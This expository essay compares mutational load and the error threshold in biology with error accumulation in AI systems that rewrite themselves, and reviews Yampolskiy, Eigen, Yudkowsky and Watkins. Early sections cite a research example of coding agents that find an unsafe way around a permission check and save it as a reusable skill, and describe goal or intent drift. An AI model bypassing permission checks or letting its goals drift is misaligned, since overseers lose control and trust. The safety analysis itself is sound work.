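# Mutational Load, the Error Threshold and Error-Prone Self-Modification in AI

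## Why compare an AI that rewrites itself with a mutating organism?

Living things occasionally make mistakes when copying their genetic material, and most of the mistakes that have any effect are harmful. Biologists study two consequences of this. Mutational load is the amount by which recurring harmful mistakes lower a population's average success at surviving and reproducing. The error threshold is the rate of mistakes above which natural selection can no longer preserve the best version of a genetic sequence. Some writers on artificial intelligence suspect that software able to rewrite itself could have similar problems, because each new version inherits the last one's errors.

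Suppose a program rewrites itself a thousand times. Most rewrites make it a little better at its work, but each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of introducing a mistake that no test catches. On average, the program will pick up ten such mistakes. Say the 212th rewrite introduces one that makes the routine for adding up test results skip the last test. The program still runs and its scores look normal. But the faulty routine now scores the versions that follow, and a later mistake that only the last test would have caught gets through. The worry is that enough mistakes like these could stop the program from improving, or make it worse.

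### Copying, mutation and selection

A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it gets copied. A bacterium is a replicator. Before it divides, it copies its DNA, a chain of usually millions of chemical letters, and each daughter cell gets a copy. Sometimes the cell copies a letter wrong, which is called a mutation. A daughter cell with a mutation copies the altered DNA when it divides, so its descendants carry the mutation too, unless a later mutation happens to reverse it.

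Fitness is the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect to leave, usually relative to others. A harmful mutation is one that lowers fitness. Selection is the effect of fitness differences on a population over time, without anyone choosing. If a mutation reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%, and a population starts with equal numbers of carriers and non-carriers, there are about 37 carriers for every 100 non-carriers after 100 generations, and fewer than one after 500. Selection therefore removes even slightly harmful mutations, but slowly, while copying keeps introducing new ones. Selection doesn't act on mutations that have no effect on the number of offspring, so these spread or disappear by chance.

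The idea of a machine that mutates goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out on paper how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the design as having a core of three working parts, a blueprint from which the core builds the next machine, and an optional extra part with no role in copying. The effect of random damage to the blueprint depends on where it falls. If it hits the plans for the core, the offspring are sterile and the line ends. If it hits only the plans for the extra part, the offspring can still reproduce, and they pass the change on. Fatal errors are in one sense the least worrying, because they cannot accumulate, and the same is true of a rewrite that leaves a program unable to start.

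### Programs that rewrite themselves

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, to its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) or to a successor it builds. The change need not be an improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code only so that detection software won't recognize them. Other programs do improve themselves, but soon stop. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might gain 20% in speed the first time it is applied to its own code, gain 3% the second time, and stop getting faster after a few more rounds.

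Recursive self-improvement also requires a system to become better at making further improvements, which Yampolskiy calls getting "better at getting better". In 2015 he called this purely theoretical and knew of no working example. Some systems now at least have the necessary structure. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several agents that edit their own code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each modified version of itself and keeps an archive of diverse versions from which new ones can branch. After each round of work, such a system retains a changed agent, which takes part in the next round.

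The effect of a change depends on which part of the system it alters. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could add a line to its own instructions telling it to run the tests first, which changes how it works. It could instead change the rule that picks its training examples so that it sees more cases of missed tests, which changes how it learns. Or it could change the procedure that revises such rules, so that the procedure searches among several candidate rules instead of making one direct adjustment. Pu and colleagues reserve the word "recursive" for systems that can revise this last procedure and reuse it. A mistake in the procedure can spoil every training rule it later produces, whereas a mistake in the added instruction spoils some patches.

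No one in this literature has yet reported close to a thousand rewrites. Of the studies for which Pu and colleagues list a length, the longest ran for 100 search iterations. In another, an agent edited its own code 15 times.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, apply biological vocabulary fairly directly to AI that rewrites itself. Proposed updates supply variation, evaluation selects among them, and whatever the system stores carries the result forward. They imagine two coding agents that find the same unsafe way around a permission check. The first uses the trick but retains nothing, so it has nothing like a mutation. The second does have something like one, because it saves the trick as a reusable skill. It earns a high score with the trick and applies it again in later jobs, and a model trained on records of those jobs may learn it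 too.

The analogy is weaker for selection. A bacterium with a harmful mutation competes with millions that lack it, whereas a self-rewriting program may have a single line of descent and no rivals. In that case, selection depends on a check, meaning any test, proof or review used to decide whether to keep a proposed change. A bug that the check does not detect is like a mutation that does not affect the number of offspring, because selection removes neither.

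### Yampolskiy's statement and where it comes from

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper contains the fullest statement of the analogy, two sentences in a long list of possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement. He compares the accumulation of errors in self-improving software to the accumulation of mutations in evolving organisms. Bugs that do not hurt performance are, he writes, "very hard to detect", so they may pass from generation to generation, building on each other, until they reach a "critical mass". The system then malfunctions, misjudges the quality of its successors, or breaks down completely.

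Misjudged successors are the most interesting of these outcomes because an AI that judges its successors badly lets more faults into them, as with the skipped test above. Similarly, mutations that damage a cell's machinery for copying and proofreading DNA raise the rate of all other mutations.

However, the argument barely explains how harmless errors could later cause damage. Most mutations with no effect on fitness continue to have none, and organisms carry large numbers of them without harm. Truly harmless bugs would also do no harm, however many accumulated. The analogy needs hidden defects that do no visible damage when they enter but do some later, and Yampolskiy's only account of how that happens is the phrase about errors building on each other. A counter with a fixed maximum, for example, works until the program grows large enough to reach it. Two routines may each contain a slip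 that matters only when a later version connects them. Delayed damage is therefore plausible in software, perhaps more so than in genes, but how often it happens is an empirical question, and the paper gives no estimate.

Yampolskiy's only cited support is reference 88, his own earlier chapter. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) has an abstract in which he challenges researchers to develop systems that can prove themselves safe even under recursive self-improvement. In a short passage of the chapter, he says he wants any safety mechanism in the original design to still work after "thousands of generations" of self-improvement without human interference. He then gives reasons to doubt that this is possible. The number of design errors grows with a system's complexity, in proportion or perhaps exponentially, and a single bug in a self-improving system would void every guarantee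 of safety. Even a finished design could acquire a bug through a "random mutation" caused by deficient hardware, or through an event such as a short circuit.

The cited chapter contains less than a reader of the 2015 paper might expect from the citation. It uses the word "mutation" and includes the claim that bigger systems contain more errors, but not the idea that undetected bugs accumulate over generations, and it has no data on any of these points. It is about safety guarantees, which a single bug is enough to break.

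The analogy has spread nonetheless. Yampolskiy repeated the passage, with the same citation, in his 2015 conference paper *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* later credited him with reviewing several papers on obstacles "like bugs accumulation". He did review the work of several people on many other obstacles, but his only source for this one was his own chapter, so it is fairest to treat the analogy as a conjecture that someone still has to work out.

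### Lost competence and changed goals

An inherited mistake can make a system less competent or change its goals. The skipped test is a competence error. A goal error would be a rewrite that drops a rule against deleting users' files or gives speed more weight than correctness. Gong and colleagues make a similar distinction between "error accumulation" and "intent drift". In their example of error accumulation, an agent writes an inaccurate summary, builds reusable skills on it, and takes the apparent success of those skills as confirmation of the summary. In their example of intent drift, a research agent comes to favour publishable findings over independent replication.

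The biological results apply most directly to competence, since fitness measures how well something performs. Some of the arithmetic also applies to goals, because if every rewrite has a small chance of altering them and nothing restores them, the alterations add up in the same way. The forum post *aci 4 seed ai is the new perpetual motion machine* suggests that small changes to a utility function, the rule by which an agent ranks outcomes, could go unnoticed and accumulate "like genetic mutations" until the function is completely different.

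Goal errors may also be harder for the system itself to notice. If its goals have shifted, it will judge its work by the new goals and find nothing wrong, whereas losing a skill makes it do worse by its own standard, which it can then investigate.

An old argument against this is that a capable agent would protect its goals. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) repeat it in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Changing a goal makes achieving it less likely, so a system pursuing the goal will resist the change, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But this argument applies to changes whose effects the agent foresees, and it gives little reason to expect protection against accidental ones, such as Gandhi taking the pill by mistake. Yampolskiy and Fox themselves list hardware and software corruption among the things that could change the values of a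 brain-modelled AI for the worse. One could also try to exempt the goals from rewriting altogether. In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy leaves open whether parts such as the encoded goals and the verification module must stay fixed, and compares them to stretches of DNA that remain nearly identical across related species.

The two kinds of error are not independent either. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, analysed an agent that can rewrite itself at every step and earns a reward between 0 and 1 per step. It discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ of the same reward now. Suppose that its choices can fall short of the best available by a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on, by its original goals, can be as large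 as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the most the agent could earn is 100. The possible loss starts at 0.01, reaches 1 after about 460 steps and reaches the full 100 after about 920. It grows because the agent discounts future rewards. A rewrite that ruins everything 900 steps from now lowers the discounted value at the time of the choice by only about 0.01, so an agent that tolerates mistakes of that size may make it.

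By contrast, if an agent always chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε, its loss is at most on the order of 2ε/(1−γ). With the same numbers, that is 2 out of 100, and it does not grow over time, because the agent has no reason, judged by its own goals, to make itself worse. So in this model an initial error in the goals does not grow, while small errors in choice can lead to a large change of goals. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no human steps in to correct it. The result therefore shows that a guarantee fails, but does not predict how a typical system would behave.

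### What a cap on self-improvement would require

Errors can accumulate without stopping improvement. Large programs contain bugs, programmers add new ones and fix old ones, and the programs keep improving. Suppose that each rewrite adds 0.1 new defects on average and repairs 5% of the defects already present. The number of defects rises until it levels off at two, where repairs match new defects. Without repair, it keeps rising. The analogy therefore implies a limit on self-improvement only if errors keep arriving faster than the system removes them until the damage cancels what each rewrite gains.

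Even that would cap progress only if the problem got worse as the system grew. If a program ten times larger also settled at two defects, mistakes would slow progress, but the program could keep improving indefinitely. Errors cap progress only if growth introduces them faster, or makes each one harder to find or more damaging, by more than it improves the system's ability to cope.

Yampolskiy's remark that errors multiply with complexity concerns how errors arise. In the 2015 paper he also suggests why they might become harder to remove. A more complex system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so a program that can analyse itself completely at the start could lose that ability as it improves. Von Neumann, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, instead saw the danger in systems that are too small. He described "a critical size below which the process of synthesis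 is degenerative" and above which machines could go on to build machines more complex than themselves. Much depends on whether checks can catch hidden defects, and neither man had measurements.

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that the rate of copying error limits how much information a biological replicator can keep. His argument starts from the fact that, if the chance of miscopying each letter stays the same, a sequence twice as long picks up twice as many mistakes each time it is copied.

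## How much harm does a steady supply of mutations do, and does it cap complexity?

The effect of those extra mistakes depends on how many are harmful. Biologists know most about this in viruses, because viral genomes are short enough for a laboratory to make mutants with one changed letter each and measure how well they reproduce.

### What new mutations do

*The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus* reports on 128 mutants of the flu virus, about 30% of which could not reproduce. Of the 90 that could, 35 were more than 15% less fit than the original virus, 47 were between 15% less fit and 5% fitter, and 7 were slightly fitter than that. Vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, and tobacco etch virus are more fragile, and around 40% of random one-letter changes kill them. *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* adds tests on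 Qβ, a virus of bacteria, in which somewhat fewer changes were fatal. Its rough conclusion is that in viruses of this kind, a third or more of changes are fatal and the others lower fitness by 10–13% on average.

Dengue virus tolerates more of its mutations. *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* tracked the frequencies of mutations in virus populations growing in human and mosquito cells. Copying errors keep creating each mutation at some rate, and a mutation that becomes more common than this rate predicts must be helping its carriers. By this method, 8–12% of mutations were fatal, 25–28% were harmful and 0.5–1.5% were beneficial. The other 60% or so had no detectable effect. Of the mutations that did have one, more than 95% were harmful or fatal.

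In humans the gap between all mutations and harmful ones is much wider. A child inherits about 6 billion letters of DNA, counting the copies from both parents, and has roughly 70 new mutations, according to *Is there still evolution in the human population?*. Biologists can't make human mutants to test, so they infer the harm from evolutionary history. *Background Selection From Unlinked Sites Causes Nonindependent Evolution of Deleterious Mutations* describes one such calculation. At 1.1 errors per 100 million letters, a child gets about 66 one-letter mutations. The calculation assumes that mutations do no harm in some 45% of the genome, which consists mainly of the remains of transposable elements, pieces of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place. That leaves 36 mutations in the rest of the genome. Over evolutionary time, this remainder has changed at 94.3% of the speed expected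 without selection, so selection has presumably removed the other 5.7% of mutations there, and 5.7% of 36 is about 2.1 harmful mutations per child.

The estimate is deliberately low. Some mutations in the transposable remains are harmful, the calculation leaves out insertions and deletions, and newer measurements put the error rate about 20% higher. Some researchers think the true number is close to ten, and *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of two to ten. So perhaps 3% to 14% of new human mutations are harmful. A random change is more likely to do harm in a tightly packed viral genome than in a human one, just as a random edit is more likely to do harm in a short routine than in a program padded with code that never runs.

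### Why milder mutations do not lighten the load

Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, and suppose that each one lowers its carrier's fitness by a fraction s. As Maxwell explains in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, the geneticist Hermann Muller compared the build-up of such mutations to a company's fleet of trucks. If the company buys two trucks a year and each lasts three years, the fleet settles at six. Mutations arrive at a rate of U per generation, and selection removes a fraction s of the existing copies each time, so a copy lasts 1/s generations on average. The mean number of harmful mutations per individual therefore settles at

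U × 1/s = U/s.

With U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the average individual carries 10 harmful mutations. If each were a tenth as harmful, the average would be 100.

The next step is to find the mean fitness. Geneticists commonly assume that the effects multiply, as *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* does, so that an individual with k harmful mutations has fitness (1 − s)^k compared with one that has none. Individuals differ in how many they carry. In a large population the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events. The average of (1 − s)^k over a Poisson distribution with mean m is e^(−sm), and substituting U/s for m gives

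mean fitness = e^(−s × U/s) = e^(−U).

The s cancels, so the mutational load is 1 − e^(−U). It depends on how many harmful mutations arrive, not on how harmful each one is. The load is about 9.5% when U = 0.1 and about 63% when U = 1. Milder mutations each do less damage, but selection takes longer to remove them, so individuals carry more of them on average.

The same answer follows from considering only individuals with no harmful mutations. A share e^(−U) of their offspring receive no new ones. For this group to remain a constant share of the population, its members must leave e^U times as many offspring as the average individual, so average fitness is e^(−U) times theirs. This argument ignores the rare mutations that reverse earlier ones and assumes a population large enough for the mutation-free group to exist. In a small population without recombination, chance can permanently eliminate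 the least mutated class, a process called Muller's ratchet.

J. B. S. Haldane worked out this kind of load in 1937. In 1950 Muller expressed it in terms of "genetic deaths", which include failures to reproduce, and the idea is now often summarised as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that is always fatal kills its first carrier, while one that kills 1% of its carriers passes through about 100 of them before it kills. Either way, each new mutation eventually causes one death. A summary on the forum LessWrong gives the example of glasses, which make short sight less dangerous, so more people eventually become short-sighted, until the total danger returns to its original level.

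The slogan is only approximate, even in the model it comes from. With U = 1, a hundred births add a hundred new harmful mutations, but the load is 63 deaths per hundred, because some of those that die carry several mutations.

### What the load means for humans

Applied to the estimates for humans, the formula gives loads that look impossible.

| Harmful mutations per generation (U) | Load | Offspring of a mutation-free individual, as a multiple of the average |
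|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 2.1 | 88% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

No human has 22,000 times the average number of children. In 1995 the geneticist Alexey Kondrashov asked in the title of a paper why we had "not died 100 times over".

Part of the answer is that the load compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, and no such person exists. Suppose U is 10 and each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.1%. The average person then carries 10,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 100. Even the luckiest person among billions would carry only about 600 fewer and be about 1.8 times as fit as average. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) builds on this point by calculating how fit the fittest person likely to occur would have to be. It finds that the variance of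 the logarithm of fitness equals the number of functional letters times the harmful mutation rate per letter times s, the fraction of fitness lost per mutation. In the example this is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, so people's fitness typically differs from the average by about 10%.

They asked whether load limits the share of the human genome that has a function. Comparisons between species suggest that it is at most about 15%, while ENCODE, a large project that mapped biochemical activity across the genome, assigned a function to 80%. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite the 2020 analysis as showing that load sets no severe limit. The case against the 80% figure therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the comparisons between species.

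The harm is still considerable. Matheson and colleagues estimate that two people typically differ in fitness by 15–40%. In their genome-wide simulations, some slightly harmful mutations also spread by chance until everyone has them, which makes the whole population a little less fit. Rarer beneficial mutations with larger effects can make up for this loss, so a lineage can keep accumulating slightly harmful mutations without declining in fitness, provided it also gains enough beneficial ones.

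A heavy load also need not shrink a population, though Muller thought it would. By his figures, harmful mutations killed about 20% of human conceptions, so three conceptions per couple produced about 2.3 children. If the load doubled, they would produce only 1.8, too few to replace the parents, and the population would eventually die out. Maxwell recounts that another geneticist, Bruce Wallace, replied with the example of bears competing for dens to hibernate in. A timid bear loses its den to an aggressive one only if dens are scarce. If the number of dens sets the number of bears, some bears will miss out however good the average bear is, and harmful mutations mostly affect which ones. This is less reassuring for a program that rewrites itself, because its designers want it to do a job well, not just as well as other damaged programs.

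### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

If each of a genome's L letters matters and has the same chance μ of a harmful copying error, then U = μL, and the load rises with the genome's length. This might seem to imply a maximum length, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about artificial intelligence, tried to calculate in a 2007 blog post, *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

Yudkowsky began by measuring selection in bits, where one bit eliminates half of the possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has kept one child in eight, which takes three halvings, or 3 bits. He put the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation. By "one mutation, one death", every letter that matters uses up the same amount of selection, however much it matters. Mammals miscopy about one letter in 100 million per generation, so a genome with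 100 million meaningful letters suffers about one harmful error per copy. He took this to be the most that 1 bit of selection could remove. There are four possible letters, so each holds 2 bits, and 100 million letters hold 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so the argument implied that at least 97% of it was junk. Yudkowsky thought the Human Genome Project supported this when it found that humans have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes.

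In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that DNA can have a function without containing much information. For example, a stretch of DNA might occur many times with small variations, and every copy might be useful even though a short description would cover them all. Yudkowsky agreed that such duplication could produce useful DNA quickly. But he replied that his limit was on the number of letters whose alteration does harm, and that copying errors alter duplicated letters as often as any others. His reply seems right, although his argument failed for other reasons.

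To check his result, Yudkowsky wrote a short program that simulated a sexual population. Each pair of parents had four children with randomly mixed genomes, and the fitter half of the children survived, which is exactly 1 bit of selection per generation. With a 10% chance of error at each position, he expected the population to maintain 10 good positions, but it maintained about 20.

The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation to run faster and tried it with 1,000 individuals, 1,000 positions and error rates from 3% to 14%. The number of good positions grew with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the rate roughly quadrupled the number, as long as there was room in the genome. Runs of 5,000 generations gave much the same result as runs of 300. A population of 100 maintained about a third fewer good positions but followed the same rule. At an error rate of 0.5%, Yudkowsky's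 argument implies a limit of about 200 good positions, but Wei Dai's population kept about 947 out of 1,000. When another commenter changed the program to asexual reproduction, the number of good positions grew with the simple inverse of the error rate, as Yudkowsky had expected.

With an error rate of one in 100 million, an inverse-square rule would allow far more letters than the human genome has. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that his calculation had failed, though he still thought evolution had limits of some kind. The failure does not prove that the genome contains more than 25 megabytes of information. However, Hledík and colleagues cite an estimate that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome. That is about 250 million letters, well above Yudkowsky's 100 million, although many of them probably hold less than 2 bits because several alternatives would work equally well.

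### How recombination removes several mutations at once

Sexual reproduction makes such a difference because of recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in their children. Suppose each parent has one harmful mutation, in a different place from the other's, and passes it to half of its children. On average, of every four children, one inherits neither mutation, two inherit one, and one inherits both. The child with neither is better off than its parents, and if the child with both dies, one death removes two mutations. An asexual parent with one harmful mutation passes it to all its offspring, except the rare one in which a new mutation reverses it.

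The effect is larger when there are more mutations. If individuals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, recombination keeps producing a standard deviation of about 100. The better half of the population then has about 80 fewer mutations than average, so if only that half breeds, one generation of selection removes about 80 mutations per genome. The population could therefore survive about 80 new harmful mutations per genome per generation while losing half of its offspring. Yudkowsky had matched the same loss with one new mutation.

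LessWrong uses a similar argument to explain the inverse square. Suppose that an organism can tolerate faults in 1% of its L letters. The average number of faults is then L/100, and the spread is the square root of that, or 0.1√L. Selecting the better half removes 0.8 times the spread. New errors arrive at a rate of μL, so the two balance when

μL = 0.08√L, or L = 0.0064/μ².

The factor 0.0064 depends on the tolerance of 1%, but a different tolerance would still give a maximum length proportional to 1/μ².

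Recombination reduces the load only if selection falls hardest on individuals with the most mutations. In the simulations, the program ranked everyone by total number of faults and removed the half with the most. If each mutation instead lowers fitness by the same fraction regardless of the others, as in the derivation of the load, mean fitness remains e^(−U) of the mutation-free level with or without sex. Natural selection is unlikely to sort animals as neatly as the program did, but competition has some of the same effect. For example, a male with many slight defects may lose a mate to one with few. *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity* reports that this happens in flour beetles, based on counts of harmful variants in individual beetles. Competition for mates can remove mutations without reducing the total number of offspring, because another male fathers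 the young that the loser would have had.

A program that rewrites itself in a single line of descent has no partner with different faults and no population from which to discard the worst half. Unless something else removes its errors, the stricter limit for asexual organisms is the better guide.

### MacKay, Worden and the speed of evolution

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed to a paper in which the physicist David MacKay had already derived the inverse-square result while studying a slightly different question, how fast selection can add information to a genome. Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022) describes MacKay's model in order to reject it. Yudkowsky had relied on a speed limit that Worden published in 1995.

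Under Worden's limit, a species whose mating pairs have N offspring on average can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. With four offspring, this is 1 bit. Worden counts information in the traits of organisms, not in their DNA. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, the species gains one bit when selection leaves only blue eyes.

In MacKay's 1999 model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation, in line with Worden. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G. In a random starting population, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of ½√G, so selecting the fitter half adds about 0.4√G good positions. A genome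 of 100 million positions would therefore gain about 4,000 good positions in one generation.

The first of Worden's two objections is that MacKay counts good positions and calls them information without defining the term. In an example from Wei Dai, Alice is taking a test of 100 true-or-false questions and knows none of the answers. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he tells her whether most of the answers are "true" or "false", and she gives that answer to every question, her expected score rises from 50 to about 54. The one bit adds about four correct answers on average by making each of her 100 answers slightly more likely to be right. In the same way, a generation of selection can make thousands of positions slightly more likely to be good without supplying thousands of bits.

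The other objection is that fitness is not a sum. Enzymes in a cell work in chains, and if one fails, the whole chain fails. Worden concludes that fitness is at least a product of many factors, and that one factor of zero makes the product zero. The virus experiments support him. A third of single changes were fatal, which would not happen if every letter made only a small, separate contribution.

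For mild mutations, though, it hardly matters whether effects are added or multiplied. MacKay's model selects individuals only by rank, and ranking them by a product of factors is the same as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. A more serious problem is that the effect of a change can depend on the rest of the genome, as when the parts of an eye have to fit together. When MacKay made fitness depend partly on pairs of positions, he still found a gain of order √G, but Worden considers this version almost additive too. How much the objection matters depends on the trait. Hledík and colleagues point out that large genetic surveys have found many traits influenced by numerous genes of small effect, which fit MacKay's model much better than protein folding does.

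They also offer a way to settle the dispute about speed. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution from what mutation and chance alone would produce. The information a population of N individuals can gain per generation is at most N times the "cost" of selection, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. The cost measures, in bits, how much individuals differ in fitness. This limit is N times higher than the older ones.

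According to Hledík and colleagues, the older limits were so strict because their derivations ignored chance. Suppose a useful gene starts in one individual. To be certain that it spreads through the whole population in one generation, a breeder would have to let only that individual reproduce. This selection has the maximum possible cost and yields one bit of information per bit of cost. If the gene instead has a slight advantage over many generations, its success is only a little more likely than by chance, but the cost falls much faster than the information gained, so the yield can approach N bits per bit of cost.

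With an effective population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness, the formula would allow 600 bits per generation, enough to specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations. The three biologists think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. So Worden's limit is not a general law, but we shouldn't expect a typical species to match MacKay's rate.

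### Watkins and the imprisoned geneticist

The rate at which a genome gains information does not determine how much it can hold. *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Chris Watkins, studies how much a genome can hold by treating breeding as a way to send messages. Watkins imagines two geneticists, Alice and Bob. Alice is in prison and can communicate with Bob only by breeding fruit flies in her cell. She chooses which flies reproduce for many generations and then releases them. Bob catches one, reads its genome and decodes the message. The longest message she can send reliably measures how much information selection can put into a genome and keep there. Bob is allowed only one fly because every fly has to carry all the information for building a fly.

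In the mathematical version, a genome is a string of L zeros and ones. Alice's message is the ideal string, and in each generation she breeds from the half of the flies that match it best. Each letter flips with probability u, and each letter of a child comes from a randomly chosen parent.

When the genome is short, a share e^(−uL) of the offspring have no new errors. If this is more than half, Alice can breed only from perfect copies and keep the whole message intact. The condition is

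e^(−uL) > ½, or L < 0.69/u.

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the message can have at most about 690 letters. This is a more careful version of Yudkowsky's argument, and it agrees with Eigen's limit.

But Alice can do much better with a genome so long that she cannot keep it accurate. Let p be the share of letters that match the ideal, which is ½ by chance alone. Mutation lowers p by 2u(p − ½) per generation. Selection raises it by about 0.8 times the standard deviation among the flies, which is √(p(1 − p)/L). For a very long genome, these two effects balance when

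p − ½ ≈ 0.2/(u√L).

A letter that matches with a probability slightly above ½ contains about 2.9(p − ½)² bits. Multiplying by L gives the total,

information ≈ 0.115/u².

The genome's length cancels out. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a genome of 10 million letters would match the ideal at only about 56% of its positions but would hold around 115,000 bits, more than 160 times what a perfectly maintained genome could. Bob can recover the message from the slight bias in millions of letters, even though no single letter is reliable, just as a pollster can detect a small lead with a large enough sample.

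The population must have at least about 1/(4u) members, or 250 in this example, to come close to this capacity. Without sex the capacity is much lower. Even if Alice bred each generation entirely from the single best fly, the capacity would be on the order of log(N)/u for a population of N. To match sexual breeding she would need a population whose size grows exponentially with 1/u, which is impractical for small error rates. Watkins also simulated 500 individuals with genomes of up to a million letters and found the same large gap between sexual and asexual breeding at low error rates.

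At the human error rate, 1/(4u) is about 25 million, far above the effective population of 10,000 that Hledík and colleagues use for humans. They therefore extended the result to smaller populations. One simulation had 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each slightly affecting the same trait. Selection made the better version of each gene only somewhat more common than it would be by chance. This maintained about 0.09 bits per gene, or 88 bits in total, while the individuals' fitness varied by only about 4%. With the same variation in fitness, strong selection that removed every error as it arose would have maintained fewer than two bits. The simulated populations held less information without recombination, or when selection was so strong that it removed useful variants along with harmful ones. How much information a real genome can hold for a given variation in fitness remains an open problem.

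We also don't know whether evolution would produce codes as diffuse as Alice's. Watkins thinks they could suit the control of growth and development, where very many letters might each have a small influence. He accepts that other parts of the genome must be exact for a cell to work at all, and that their total length cannot be much greater than 1/u.

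## What is the error threshold, and how firm is it?

Watkins's limit of roughly 1/u letters for the exact parts of a genome is essentially the one Eigen found in 1971. Eigen wanted to know how molecules could have kept copying themselves before cells existed, when copying was presumably very inaccurate. The simplest version of his model has only two kinds of sequence.

### Eigen's model

The best sequence, or master, replicates σ times as fast as any other. Copying gets each of its L letters wrong with probability μ, so a copy is perfect with probability

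Q = (1 − μ)^L ≈ e^(−μL).

Every imperfect copy is a mutant, and all mutants replicate equally fast. The model ignores the tiny chance that a further error turns a mutant back into the master. In the time a mutant leaves one copy, the master leaves σ copies, and σQ of them are perfect. If σQ is greater than 1, the master outgrows the mutants until the supply of new mutants balances its advantage. If σQ is less than 1, its share shrinks towards zero, even in a population that starts with nothing else. So the master persists only if

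σQ > 1, or L < ln(σ)/μ.

This is the error threshold. It gives the following maximum lengths.

| Error rate per letter (μ) | σ = 2 | σ = 10 | σ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 69 | 230 | 690 |
| 10^−4 | 6,900 | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| 10^−9 | 690 million | 2.3 billion | 6.9 billion |

The maximum sequence length depends much more on copying accuracy than on selective advantage, σ. Copying a hundred times as accurately allows a sequence a hundred times as long, but raising σ from 10 to 1,000 only triples the length. The column for σ = 2 matches Watkins's figure of 0.69/u, because Alice bred from the better half of her flies.

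### The cloud of mutants

Below the threshold, the master's share of the population settles at (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1). With σ = 10 and an error rate of 1%, this is 30% for a sequence of 100 letters, 4% for 200 letters and 1% for 220 letters. Almost every member of the population therefore has at least one error well before the limit is reached. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster called this cloud of related mutants around a rare master a quasispecies.

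The loss of the master is often called an error catastrophe, but *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) stresses that the approach to it is gradual. The average growth rate doesn't jump either. Below the threshold it is σQ, so the load is 1 − Q, the 1 − e^(−U) of the previous section. At the threshold the average growth rate reaches that of the mutants. In this model, more errors then do no further harm, because the master's growth advantage is already gone.

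Some evidence suggests that real viruses form such clouds. Bull and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit specimen of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, and let it multiply under unchanged conditions. The fitness of its descendants fell back to that of the culture it came from. The likely explanation is that the specimen was one of the rare fit members of a cloud, and its descendants formed the cloud again.

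Past the threshold, the model has the population spread evenly over all possible sequences. No real population could do this, since there are about 10^138 ways to write 230 letters in a four-letter alphabet. A finite population wanders among them instead. Biologists have described this state as a loss of information, a breakdown of adaptation, or the point at which mutation overpowers selection. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, object to all of these descriptions. They calculate the selective advantage of the mutants as a group over the master, which in Eigen's notation is

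1/(σQ) − 1.

It is negative below the threshold, zero at the threshold and positive above it. Selection therefore still acts above the threshold, but it favours the mutants, which replicate slowly but can't be damaged any further. Tejero and colleagues conclude that the population has adapted to a high error rate and is not in crisis.

They are right about selection. But if the master had an ability that the mutants lack, the population has adapted by losing it. Anyone who wanted that ability for its own sake would still call this a loss.

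### Why other texts give other formulas

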